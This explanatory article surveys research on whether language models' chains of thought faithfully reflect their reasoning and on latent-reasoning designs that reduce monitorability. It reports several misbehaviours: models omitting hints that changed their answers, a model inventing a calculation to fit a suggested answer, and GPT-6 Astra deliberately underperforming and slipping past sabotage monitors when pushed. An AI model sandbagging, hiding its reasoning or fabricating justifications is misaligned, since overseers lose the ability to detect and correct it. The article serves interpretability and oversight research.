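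| Problems, with the share Llama normally solves | Probe, 10% of chain | Probe, 50% | Probe, whole chain | BERT, 50% of chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (62%) | 51.5% | 60.1% | 69.4% | 53.5% |
| Chinese school exams (28%) | 67.7% | 67.2% | 70.9% | 64.3% |
| Olympiad (22%) | 75.1% | 76.5% | 75.9% | 67.4% |

The probe did best on the hardest problems, where seeing more of the chain barely helped. It may have been detecting which questions were difficult, since BERT also did fairly well on them. The probe's lead over BERT suggests that the activations contain information beyond the text, but BERT is a small model with little mathematical ability, and a stronger model might have matched the probe using the text alone.

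Predicting whether the model will answer correctly is also easier than finding the answer. Afzal and colleagues gave Llama 100 school exam problems, interrupted it halfway through each chain of thought, and asked for its answer. It was right 33 times, compared with 24 without a chain and 47 when the chain was almost complete. In many of these problems, Llama still needed the second half of the chain to answer correctly.

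Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, studied the intermediate answers that reasoning models often write before settling on a final one. For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, a set of competition-style problems, their probe judged whether the next intermediate answer would be correct:

| Position on the way to the intermediate answer | Probe accuracy |
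|---|---|
| 10% | 65% |
| 50% | 69% |
| 95% | 74% |
| At the answer | 79% |

About 77% of the intermediate answers were correct, so a probe that always predicted "correct" would have been almost as accurate. The AUROC of 0.84 is more informative because it doesn't depend on the share of correct answers. The AUROC was 0.82 on easier school problems, 0.80 on harder competition problems and 0.67 on logic puzzles.

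Zhang and colleagues did not report comparing their probe with a text-only classifier. They found that a similar probe worked much worse on an ordinary Llama model, which suggests that training on long chains strengthens the signal. However, the two models also write differently, so the probe could be picking up traces of hesitant wording.

If the model made full use of this information, it would stop once it had a correct answer. But stopping the chain when the probe was 85% confident reduced token use by about 24%, while accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 88.2%. *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model* (Lee, Sun and colleagues, 2025) found that disabling as few as three attention heads could stop a model trained on a single number game from checking its answers.

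### What happens when researchers change the chain or the decision?

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, used the logit lens at each written step in nine open models. They counted a model as committed if the correct answer's token had a probability above 30%, and compared this with whether the text had already stated the correct answer. Commitment and text matched at 61.9% of steps.

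That figure is hard to interpret. The measure tracks only the correct answer, so a model firmly committed to a wrong answer counts as uncommitted. On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, the match was 90% for the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, 19% for the 14-billion version and 90% for the 32-billion version. Such large differences within one model family suggest that the measure depends on something other than how the models reason.

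Their interventions are more convincing. Li and colleagues picked out mismatched steps during which the probability of the answer hardly changed. Replacing the text of these steps barely changed accuracy, while replacing neighbouring or random steps lowered it more. Many of the steps therefore contributed little to the answer, even though they read like normal reasoning.

Researchers can also change the decision and see whether the chain changes to fit. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) did this with five models of up to 9 billion parameters on yes-or-no questions. They found a direction in the activations that separated "yes" from "no" before the chain began, then steered along it while the model wrote. Steering along this direction changed answers more often than steering with vectors of the same length at right angles to it.

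In one example, the model first correctly called a sentence about Lionel Messi implausible. When steered toward "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible. In other cases, the model stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow.

The steering continued through the final answer, so it may have promoted "yes" or "no" directly. It also had little success in the one reasoning model that Cox and colleagues tested. Steering was more successful in *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026), which tested reasoning models that were deciding whether to use a tool. It changed the decision in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and benchmark, and the models often justified the new choice in their chains. These experiments show that a model can adapt its chain to an imposed decision, but they don't show how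 often this happens without steering.

### Hints that the chain doesn't mention

Hint experiments test whether a chain gives the true reasons for an answer. Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question. Researchers ask again, adding that a professor thinks the answer is B. If the model now answers B, the hint probably influenced it, although some answers change by chance between runs. The researchers then check whether the chain mentions the hint.

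Turpin and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this experiment with less obvious cues. According to *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), the cues changed the models' answers, but the explanations never mentioned them. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues shortened the written reasoning or inserted mistakes into it, and models often gave the same answer anyway.

Cox and colleagues point out that such a test counts a model as unfaithful when it ignores an inserted mistake, although users would usually rather it ignore the mistake than give a wrong answer.

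In 2025, researchers at Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. *Committed Before Reasoning* reports that the models mentioned the hints they had used in 25% to 39% of cases, while Cox and colleagues put the figure at under 20%. The higher figures are probably averages for whole models, and the lower one may be for particular kinds of hint.

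Newer figures are higher. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 open reasoning models:

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in the reasoning | 55.4% |
| Only in the visible answer | 0.5% |
| In both | 32.3% |
| Nowhere | 11.8% |

The reasoning therefore acknowledged the hint in about 88% of cases, which shows how much a user can miss by reading only the visible answer. It doesn't show that models have become more faithful since 2025, because the models and hints were different.

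Researchers disagree about what an unmentioned hint proves. The chain is unfaithful by the definition used here, because it leaves out something that changed the answer. Someone who read only the chain would wrongly expect the same answer without the hint. This is a serious problem if people use the chain to find out why a model made a decision.

One objection is that a model doesn't need written steps to follow a hint, so its failure to mention the hint may reveal little about a long calculation that it can do only in writing. A 2025 paper that Boppana and colleagues cite makes this argument in its title, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*.

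A second objection is that an incomplete chain can still be accurate in the steps it does include. Boppana and colleagues note that training mainly rewards correct final answers. Relevant and truthful steps usually help a model reach those answers, while disclosing every influence usually doesn't.

The model may also have no record of the influence. Researchers detect it by comparing two runs, but the model has access to only one. This would help explain the omission, but the chain would still mislead its reader.

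### Working backwards from a suggested answer

Attribution graphs can show how a hint enters a calculation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt in which a user asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, and said he had worked it out by hand and got 4. The model replied that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 was 4, so the answer was 4.

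The model can't calculate that cosine in its activations. The graph showed that it had instead combined the suggested 4 with the 5 in the question to find the number that would lead to 4:

$$4 \div 5 = 0.8$$

The written steps present 0.8 as the result of a calculation, but the model produced it to fit the conclusion. The value is wrong whether 23,423 is in radians or degrees, since the true cosine is about 0.76 in radians and 0.92 in degrees.

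For comparison, the researchers replaced the cosine with the square root of 0.64, which is 0.8. The written steps were much the same, but the graph now contained features for computing a square root. The graphs therefore show whether the model did a calculation or made it up, even when the written numbers are the same.

This is more direct evidence of unfaithful reasoning than an unmentioned hint, because the written steps are false about where a number came from. But it is a single example, traced in a replacement model, and doesn't show how often models reason backwards.

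### Monitoring GPT-6 Astra

Monitorability is the extent to which someone reading a chain of thought can detect a particular behaviour, such as sabotage. A chain can be monitorable without being completely faithful, because it can leave out many influences on the model's output and still reveal that the model is deliberately doing a task badly.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra's release in September, reports that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

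OpenAI found no evidence that Astra hides reasoning in ordinary-looking text, and infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of chain, since only a short inference can stay unwritten.

Most of this evidence comes from tests that instructed Astra to avoid detection, so it shows what the model can do rather than what it usually does. In OpenAI's other evaluations, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate safety and security restrictions.

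The overview doesn't explain the decline in monitorability. Astra's ability to make four or five hops without writing them out could contribute, because it leaves less reasoning for a monitor to read. Shorter chains alone probably don't explain the decline, because the model card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability for Astra than for Sol "across most output token lengths". OpenAI says it is still investigating, and that the results make it important to develop ways of auditing a model beyond reading its chain of thought.

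## What changes when activations are fed back instead of words?

In an ordinary transformer, a result from the upper layers can return to the lower layers only as a written token. Several newer designs feed activations back instead of the token or alongside it, so a long calculation can run without appearing in the text. These designs differ in where the loop runs and how often.

The table compares them for an imaginary model with 32 layers. The last column gives the number of consecutive layers a result can pass through without having to become a word.

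| Design | What returns to a lower layer | Layers in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chain of thought | The sampled token | 32 |
| Implicit chain of thought | Nothing | 32 |
| Looped transformer whose middle 16 layers run four times | The current token's hidden state | 80 |
| Coconut with six latent steps | The last hidden state | 224 |
| Full-bandwidth transformer over 1,000 tokens | The last hidden state, combined with the token | 32,000 |

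### Training the written steps away

Implicit chain of thought changes a model's training but not its architecture. In a 2024 method from Deng and colleagues, a model first learns to solve problems with written steps. The researchers then remove the steps one at a time, training the model further after each removal, until it answers without writing any. The model gains no layers, so it can learn to do without the written steps only if the work fits into a single forward pass.

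Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, proved that this kind of training can succeed on a problem called k-parity. The input is a row of values, each 1 or −1. Only a secret set $S$ of $k$ positions matters, and the answer is the product of the values there:

$$y = \prod_{j \in S} b_j$$

The model has to learn from examples which positions matter. Answers alone help little, because the product of any smaller group of relevant values is statistically unrelated to $y$. Earlier theory shows that gradient-based training on answers alone can fail to beat guessing unless the number of examples grows faster than any polynomial in the input's length. Written steps make the problem easy because each step is the product of only two earlier values.

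With eight relevant positions, the written chain has seven steps: four products of pairs, two products of those, and the answer. The new method removes them in three stages:

1. The model sees all seven steps, and layer 1 learns to multiply the right pairs.
2. Blanks replace the four pair products. Layer 1 now supplies them, and layer 2 learns to combine them.
3. Blanks also replace the next two products, and layer 3 learns to produce the answer.

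For 1,024 relevant positions, this takes ten stages and ten layers, while removing one step at a time would take 1,023 stages. The number of training examples grows only polynomially with input length, as it does with written steps.

The proof assumes a much simplified transformer. Attention depends only on position, and the MLP is a fixed function that already multiplies the two values attention has averaged, so the model only has to learn which positions to attend to. A mask restricts each step to results from lower levels of the calculation. The model also mixes old and new vectors through gates instead of simply adding them. Training takes one gradient step per stage and rounds the weights to integers.

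Parity also suits this treatment especially well, because a model can compute many of the products in parallel. The blanks stay in the input and serve as working space, like filler tokens. The proof doesn't show that the same treatment would work for a long chain in which every step depends on the one before.

### Coconut's latent steps

Coconut, which Hao and colleagues introduced in 2024, skips the sampler for a fixed number of steps. The model takes its last hidden state and uses it as the next input, where a word's embedding would normally go. In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) give the rule as

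$$z_k = h^{(L)}_{p_k - 1}$$

Here $L$ is the number of layers, $p_k$ is the position of latent step $k$, and $z_k$ is the vector that enters the bottom layer at that position. After the last latent step, the model writes its answer in ordinary tokens. Each latent step is a full forward pass, so it adds as much serial depth as a written token and takes about as much compute.

Many models use the same matrix to embed tokens and to score them. In such a model, picking the most probable token roughly means finding the embedding closest in direction to the last hidden state. If the state is already close to a token's embedding, feeding it back has nearly the same effect as feeding back the token. The state can also carry information that the token would leave out.

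Training scores only the answer, so nothing directly requires the third vector to represent the third step of a solution. Sheffield and colleagues are also concerned that early vectors may acquire meanings that match no human concept, because without sampling between passes, training can adjust those vectors through their effect on later ones.

### Do the latent steps do the reasoning?

Chang and colleagues argue that Coconut-style vectors are compressed versions of written steps. A linear map could turn these vectors into good approximations of the hidden states at the end of written steps. When they applied the model's vocabulary matrix to the vectors, the top word matched the corresponding written step 38% of the time.

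They also changed the vectors and recorded how often the final answer changed.

| Intervention | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| Remove all latent steps | 10.7% |
| Keep only the first latent step | 8.7% |
| Rotate an early vector toward the correct answer | 21.5% |
| Adjust an early vector by one gradient step toward the correct answer | 24.1% |
| Replace the latent steps with another question's | 2.5% |
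| Replace a written chain with another question's | 95.0% |

The first and fifth rows are evidence against latent reasoning, although Chang and colleagues take the results as support for it. The model gave the same answer about 89% of the time with no latent steps, and almost always when the steps came from a different question. It probably found most answers by a shortcut from the question itself, which it can still access through attention. The two targeted edits show that the vectors can affect the answer, but the researchers needed the correct answer to choose those edits.

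The paper also reports that 48.3% of the latent transplants moved the model toward the other question's answer, compared with 30.0% for written chains. It describes this as a transfer of reasoning plans. If the figure counts any increase in that answer's probability, about half the transplants would produce an increase by chance.

Other latent designs do better on such tests. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (Engels, McDougall and colleagues, 2026) cites work on CODI, which trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into continuous vectors. In that work, researchers could read intermediate steps with the logit lens, and patching the vectors changed the model's behaviour as they expected. Whether a model reasons through its latent steps therefore seems to depend on the training method, and good accuracy alone doesn't show that it does.

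### Running the same layers again

A looped transformer repeats a block of layers before it picks each token. If $f$ is the block and $h^{[r]}$ the hidden state after $r$ rounds, then

$$h^{[r+1]} = f\big(h^{[r]}\big), \qquad r = 0, \dots, R-1$$

Most recent versions have ordinary layers before and after the loop, according to *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). Some run a fixed number of rounds, while others stop when the state hardly changes between rounds. With $m$ layers in the loop, $n$ outside it and $R$ rounds, a token passes through $n + Rm$ layers. Extra rounds need no extra weights, but each takes as much computation as running $m$ new layers would.

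A 2025 Google paper found that a model with $k$ layers looped $L$ times performed nearly as well as an ordinary model with $k \times L$ layers on many reasoning tasks, as the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *OpenAI新Transformer火了，Astra架构首次曝光* (2026). The same article says that a looped model with 3.5 billion parameters performed like a model with 50 billion. Even if that is right, comparing parameter counts isn't a fair way to judge efficiency, because a small model with enough loops can use as much computing per token as a much larger one.

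The loop ends when the model picks a token, and the next column starts from an embedding again. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* points out that, unlike in a classic recurrent network, no hidden state therefore builds up without limit over a whole text. Extra rounds on one token presumably stop helping at some point. Looping lets a model do more work between words, but a longer chain of reasoning still has to pass through the text.

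### A continuous state along the whole text

The full-bandwidth transformer removes that restriction. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, combine the sampled token's embedding $e_t$ with the previous column's last hidden state $h_{t-1}$ and use the result as the next input:

$$u_t = W^H h_{t-1} \odot \sigma(W^G e_t)$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ turns the token into a set of gates between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies each number in the transformed hidden state by its gate. The model still writes ordinary text, but it can now also pass an intermediate result from one token to the next through the gated hidden state.

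Wang and colleagues say that feeding activations back doesn't asymptotically increase the total serial depth during writing, since an ordinary model that writes $T$ tokens also runs $T$ passes of $L$ layers. But when activations are fed back, the path from one pass to the next can stay in the activations, so the opaque serial depth grows from about $L$ layers to about $T \times L$.

Training is the main difficulty because each position's input now depends on the activations at the previous position, so the hardware can no longer process all positions at once. Wang and colleagues approximate the loop with repeated passes over the text. The first pass is ordinary. In the second, each position receives the previous position's state from the first pass, and a third pass does the same with the states from the second. A model trained with at most two passes became unstable when the feedback ran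 for longer, but using three passes in just 3% of the batches kept it stable.

Their models had 1 billion parameters and trained on up to 400 billion tokens. They matched or approached ordinary models trained on about 1.5 times as many tokens. In one run, 75% of batches used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, an average of 1.28 passes per batch. If the main models used a similar mix, training them took roughly 15% less computing than training the ordinary models they matched.

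Another comparison kept the weights the same and turned the feedback on or off while the model wrote. Feedback improved results on GSM8K and two sets of programming problems, and often made the solutions shorter. It added less than 1% to the compute per token. This is good evidence that a continuous state helps alongside written reasoning, at least in a small model.

This evidence doesn't show that latent steps can replace written ones when both use the same amount of computation. A fair test of Coconut would give one model as many latent steps as another gets written tokens. A fair test of a looped model would count every round. The models would also need equal training, since a model that has seen many written solutions may do better for that reason alone. Chang and colleagues note that most work on Coconut-style reasoning has used small models, and their own tests go up to 8 billion parameters.

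### DiffusionGemma's canvas

Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma, released in June 2026, feeds a continuous state back while it revises many tokens at once. It starts with a canvas of 256 random tokens and improves all of them in up to 48 rounds, though it usually needs 12 to 16. Attention works in both directions, so later tokens can influence earlier ones. When the canvas is finished, the model adds it to the text and starts another.

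Each round passes on a provisional token for every position and a vector that mixes the possible tokens:

$$S^t = \mathrm{softmax}(\ell^t / \tau_t)\, W_E$$

The scores $\ell^t$ come from the last layer, $\tau_t$ controls how strongly the mixture favours high-scoring tokens, and $W_E$ holds the embeddings. If the probabilities at a position are 70% for "cat" and 30% for "dog", its vector is 0.7 times the embedding of "cat" plus 0.3 times that of "dog".

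Engels and colleagues compared upper bounds on its opaque serial depth with the bound for Gemma 4 26B A4B, the ordinary model it is based on.

| Model | Upper bound on opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 21,235 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can interpret what passes between rounds | 23,571 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they can't | 608,016 |

The depth is either 1.1 or 28.6 times as large, depending on how one classifies the mixed vectors. To test whether the vectors carry hidden information, the researchers reduced them to the tokens with a probability above 3%. Scores on coding, mathematics and science benchmarks stayed normal. Even in the first rounds, more than 85% of the remaining tokens matched or resembled words that ended up at or near the same position. This measure is generous, since "near" meant up to ten positions away and a common word could match by chance.

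The result supports the lower figure for this model. But Redwood Research's stricter rule excludes sums of token embeddings because ordinary text never contains them, so applying it would probably support the higher figure. Engels and colleagues warn that their conclusion may not hold for other designs or after heavy reinforcement learning.

In tests of how much a monitor could learn from the model's output, DiffusionGemma did about as well as Gemma 4. The tests mostly involved several canvases, and between canvases the model works from left to right like any other. Within one canvas, the finished text can be misleading, because reasoning that appears after an answer may have helped produce it. When asked to state how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800 and then give its reasoning, the model first put 9. After filling in the reasoning, it changed the answer to 8, which is correct.

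In another case, a step disappeared completely from the finished text. The model had to continue a number sequence and write "Gold" in place of every final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the following numbers, and only then replaced it with "Gold". A monitor that saved the earlier rounds could still find the 3.

### Can one vector hold several paths?

A written token commits the model to one option, while a continuous vector could combine several, as in the mixture of "cat" and "dog". Suppose a path through a graph can start at node 3 or node 8. A model that writes its steps has to try one and perhaps go back to try the other. A latent step could represent both nodes, and the next step could represent every node reachable from either, so the model would search all the branches at once. Huang and colleagues cite theoretical papers that prove advantages for continuous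 chains of thought.

Such mixtures are mathematically possible, but a real model must also learn to process each option without confusing it with the others. An ordinary transformer may already do some of this across its columns, since the small path-finding models in earlier experiments encoded both correct paths before writing one.

DiffusionGemma gives the idea limited support. In round 3 of the question about square numbers, its predictions mixed two versions of the text about equally, one with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer. The two-digit answer would shift every later word one place to the right. By round 4, only the one-digit version remained. Engels and colleagues compare this to a search that keeps several candidates, but they found it only for the positions of words, not for different lines of reasoning.

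Limiting the vectors to probable tokens doesn't settle the question either, because the limited vectors could still mix several tokens. Benchmark scores tended to rise as the researchers allowed more tokens, so the alternatives may be useful. In Coconut-style models, the transplant results are evidence against the claim that the latent steps contain a search through possible solutions. Replacing the steps with those from another question changed only 2.5% of the answers, and it should have changed more if they contained such a search.

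### What OpenAI has said about Astra

OpenAI's release documents for GPT-6 Astra don't establish that it loops. The safety overview doesn't discuss the architecture. The training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how OpenAI's reasoning models learn through reinforcement learning to produce a long chain of thought before they respond, but it doesn't describe the layers.

The claim that Astra loops comes from press reports. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that some experts see the model as a dangerous step toward opaque reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the company is committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable. Reviewers at Latent Space who had early access call Astra "lightly looped" but give no source.

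Pachocki's most specific statement, which Sheffield and colleagues quote, is that the computation depth of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This limits how much looping there can be, but doesn't determine the design. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4's number of layers. If it were 100, Astra could have 100 layers that all run twice, 20 layers that run once and 40 that run four times, or 180 different layers and no loop.

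Pachocki's count makes some designs unlikely. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* describes the fear that models will send their final activations back to the first layer instead of writing a chain of thought. People in AI safety call this "neuralese". Over 1,000 tokens, the loop could make the computation 1,000 times as deep as a single pass. If Pachocki counted every path that stays in the activations, Astra can't use this kind of loop.

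### Does looping explain Astra's unwritten reasoning?

Subramani suggests that a second round through the early layers explains Astra's four or five hops. This explanation fits the back-patching experiments on older models. Looping would help with the kind of question on which Astra improved most clearly.

Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, doubts that looping is special. He argues that repeated layers add computation before the next token, just as ordinary layers do. A looped model may need fewer written steps, but he expects the same of a larger model, and gives GPT-5.6 Sol compared with the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna as an example. Engels and colleagues also say that unwritten reasoning increases as ordinary models grow. Scores on multi-hop questions were already rising before Astra.

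Tomek Korbak, an alignment researcher at OpenAI, says Astra is harder to monitor because it is more intelligent, not because of "architecture changes", according to Gizmodo. He also said he was "deeply worried" about losing the chain of thought as models evolve. His explanation concerns what Astra writes or leaves out when it reasons in text, so it doesn't directly explain how Astra answers without written reasoning.

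The limit on depth doesn't rule out looping as the cause. Subramani's estimates suggest that Astra makes about twice as many hops as Sol, which a model could plausibly achieve by running some layers twice. But Astra may also store more facts, retrieve them in earlier layers or have more layers to begin with, so a larger model without looping could produce the same scores.

OpenAI could separate these explanations by running Astra with different numbers of loops on the same questions. If looping is responsible, fewer loops should hurt four-hop questions much more than single-fact questions. The single-fact questions are needed as a control because a model trained with loops might work badly on any question without them. A stronger test would train two models of equal depth on the same data, one that loops its layers and one whose layers are all separate. If both did equally well, the extra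 depth would explain the gain, not the looping itself.
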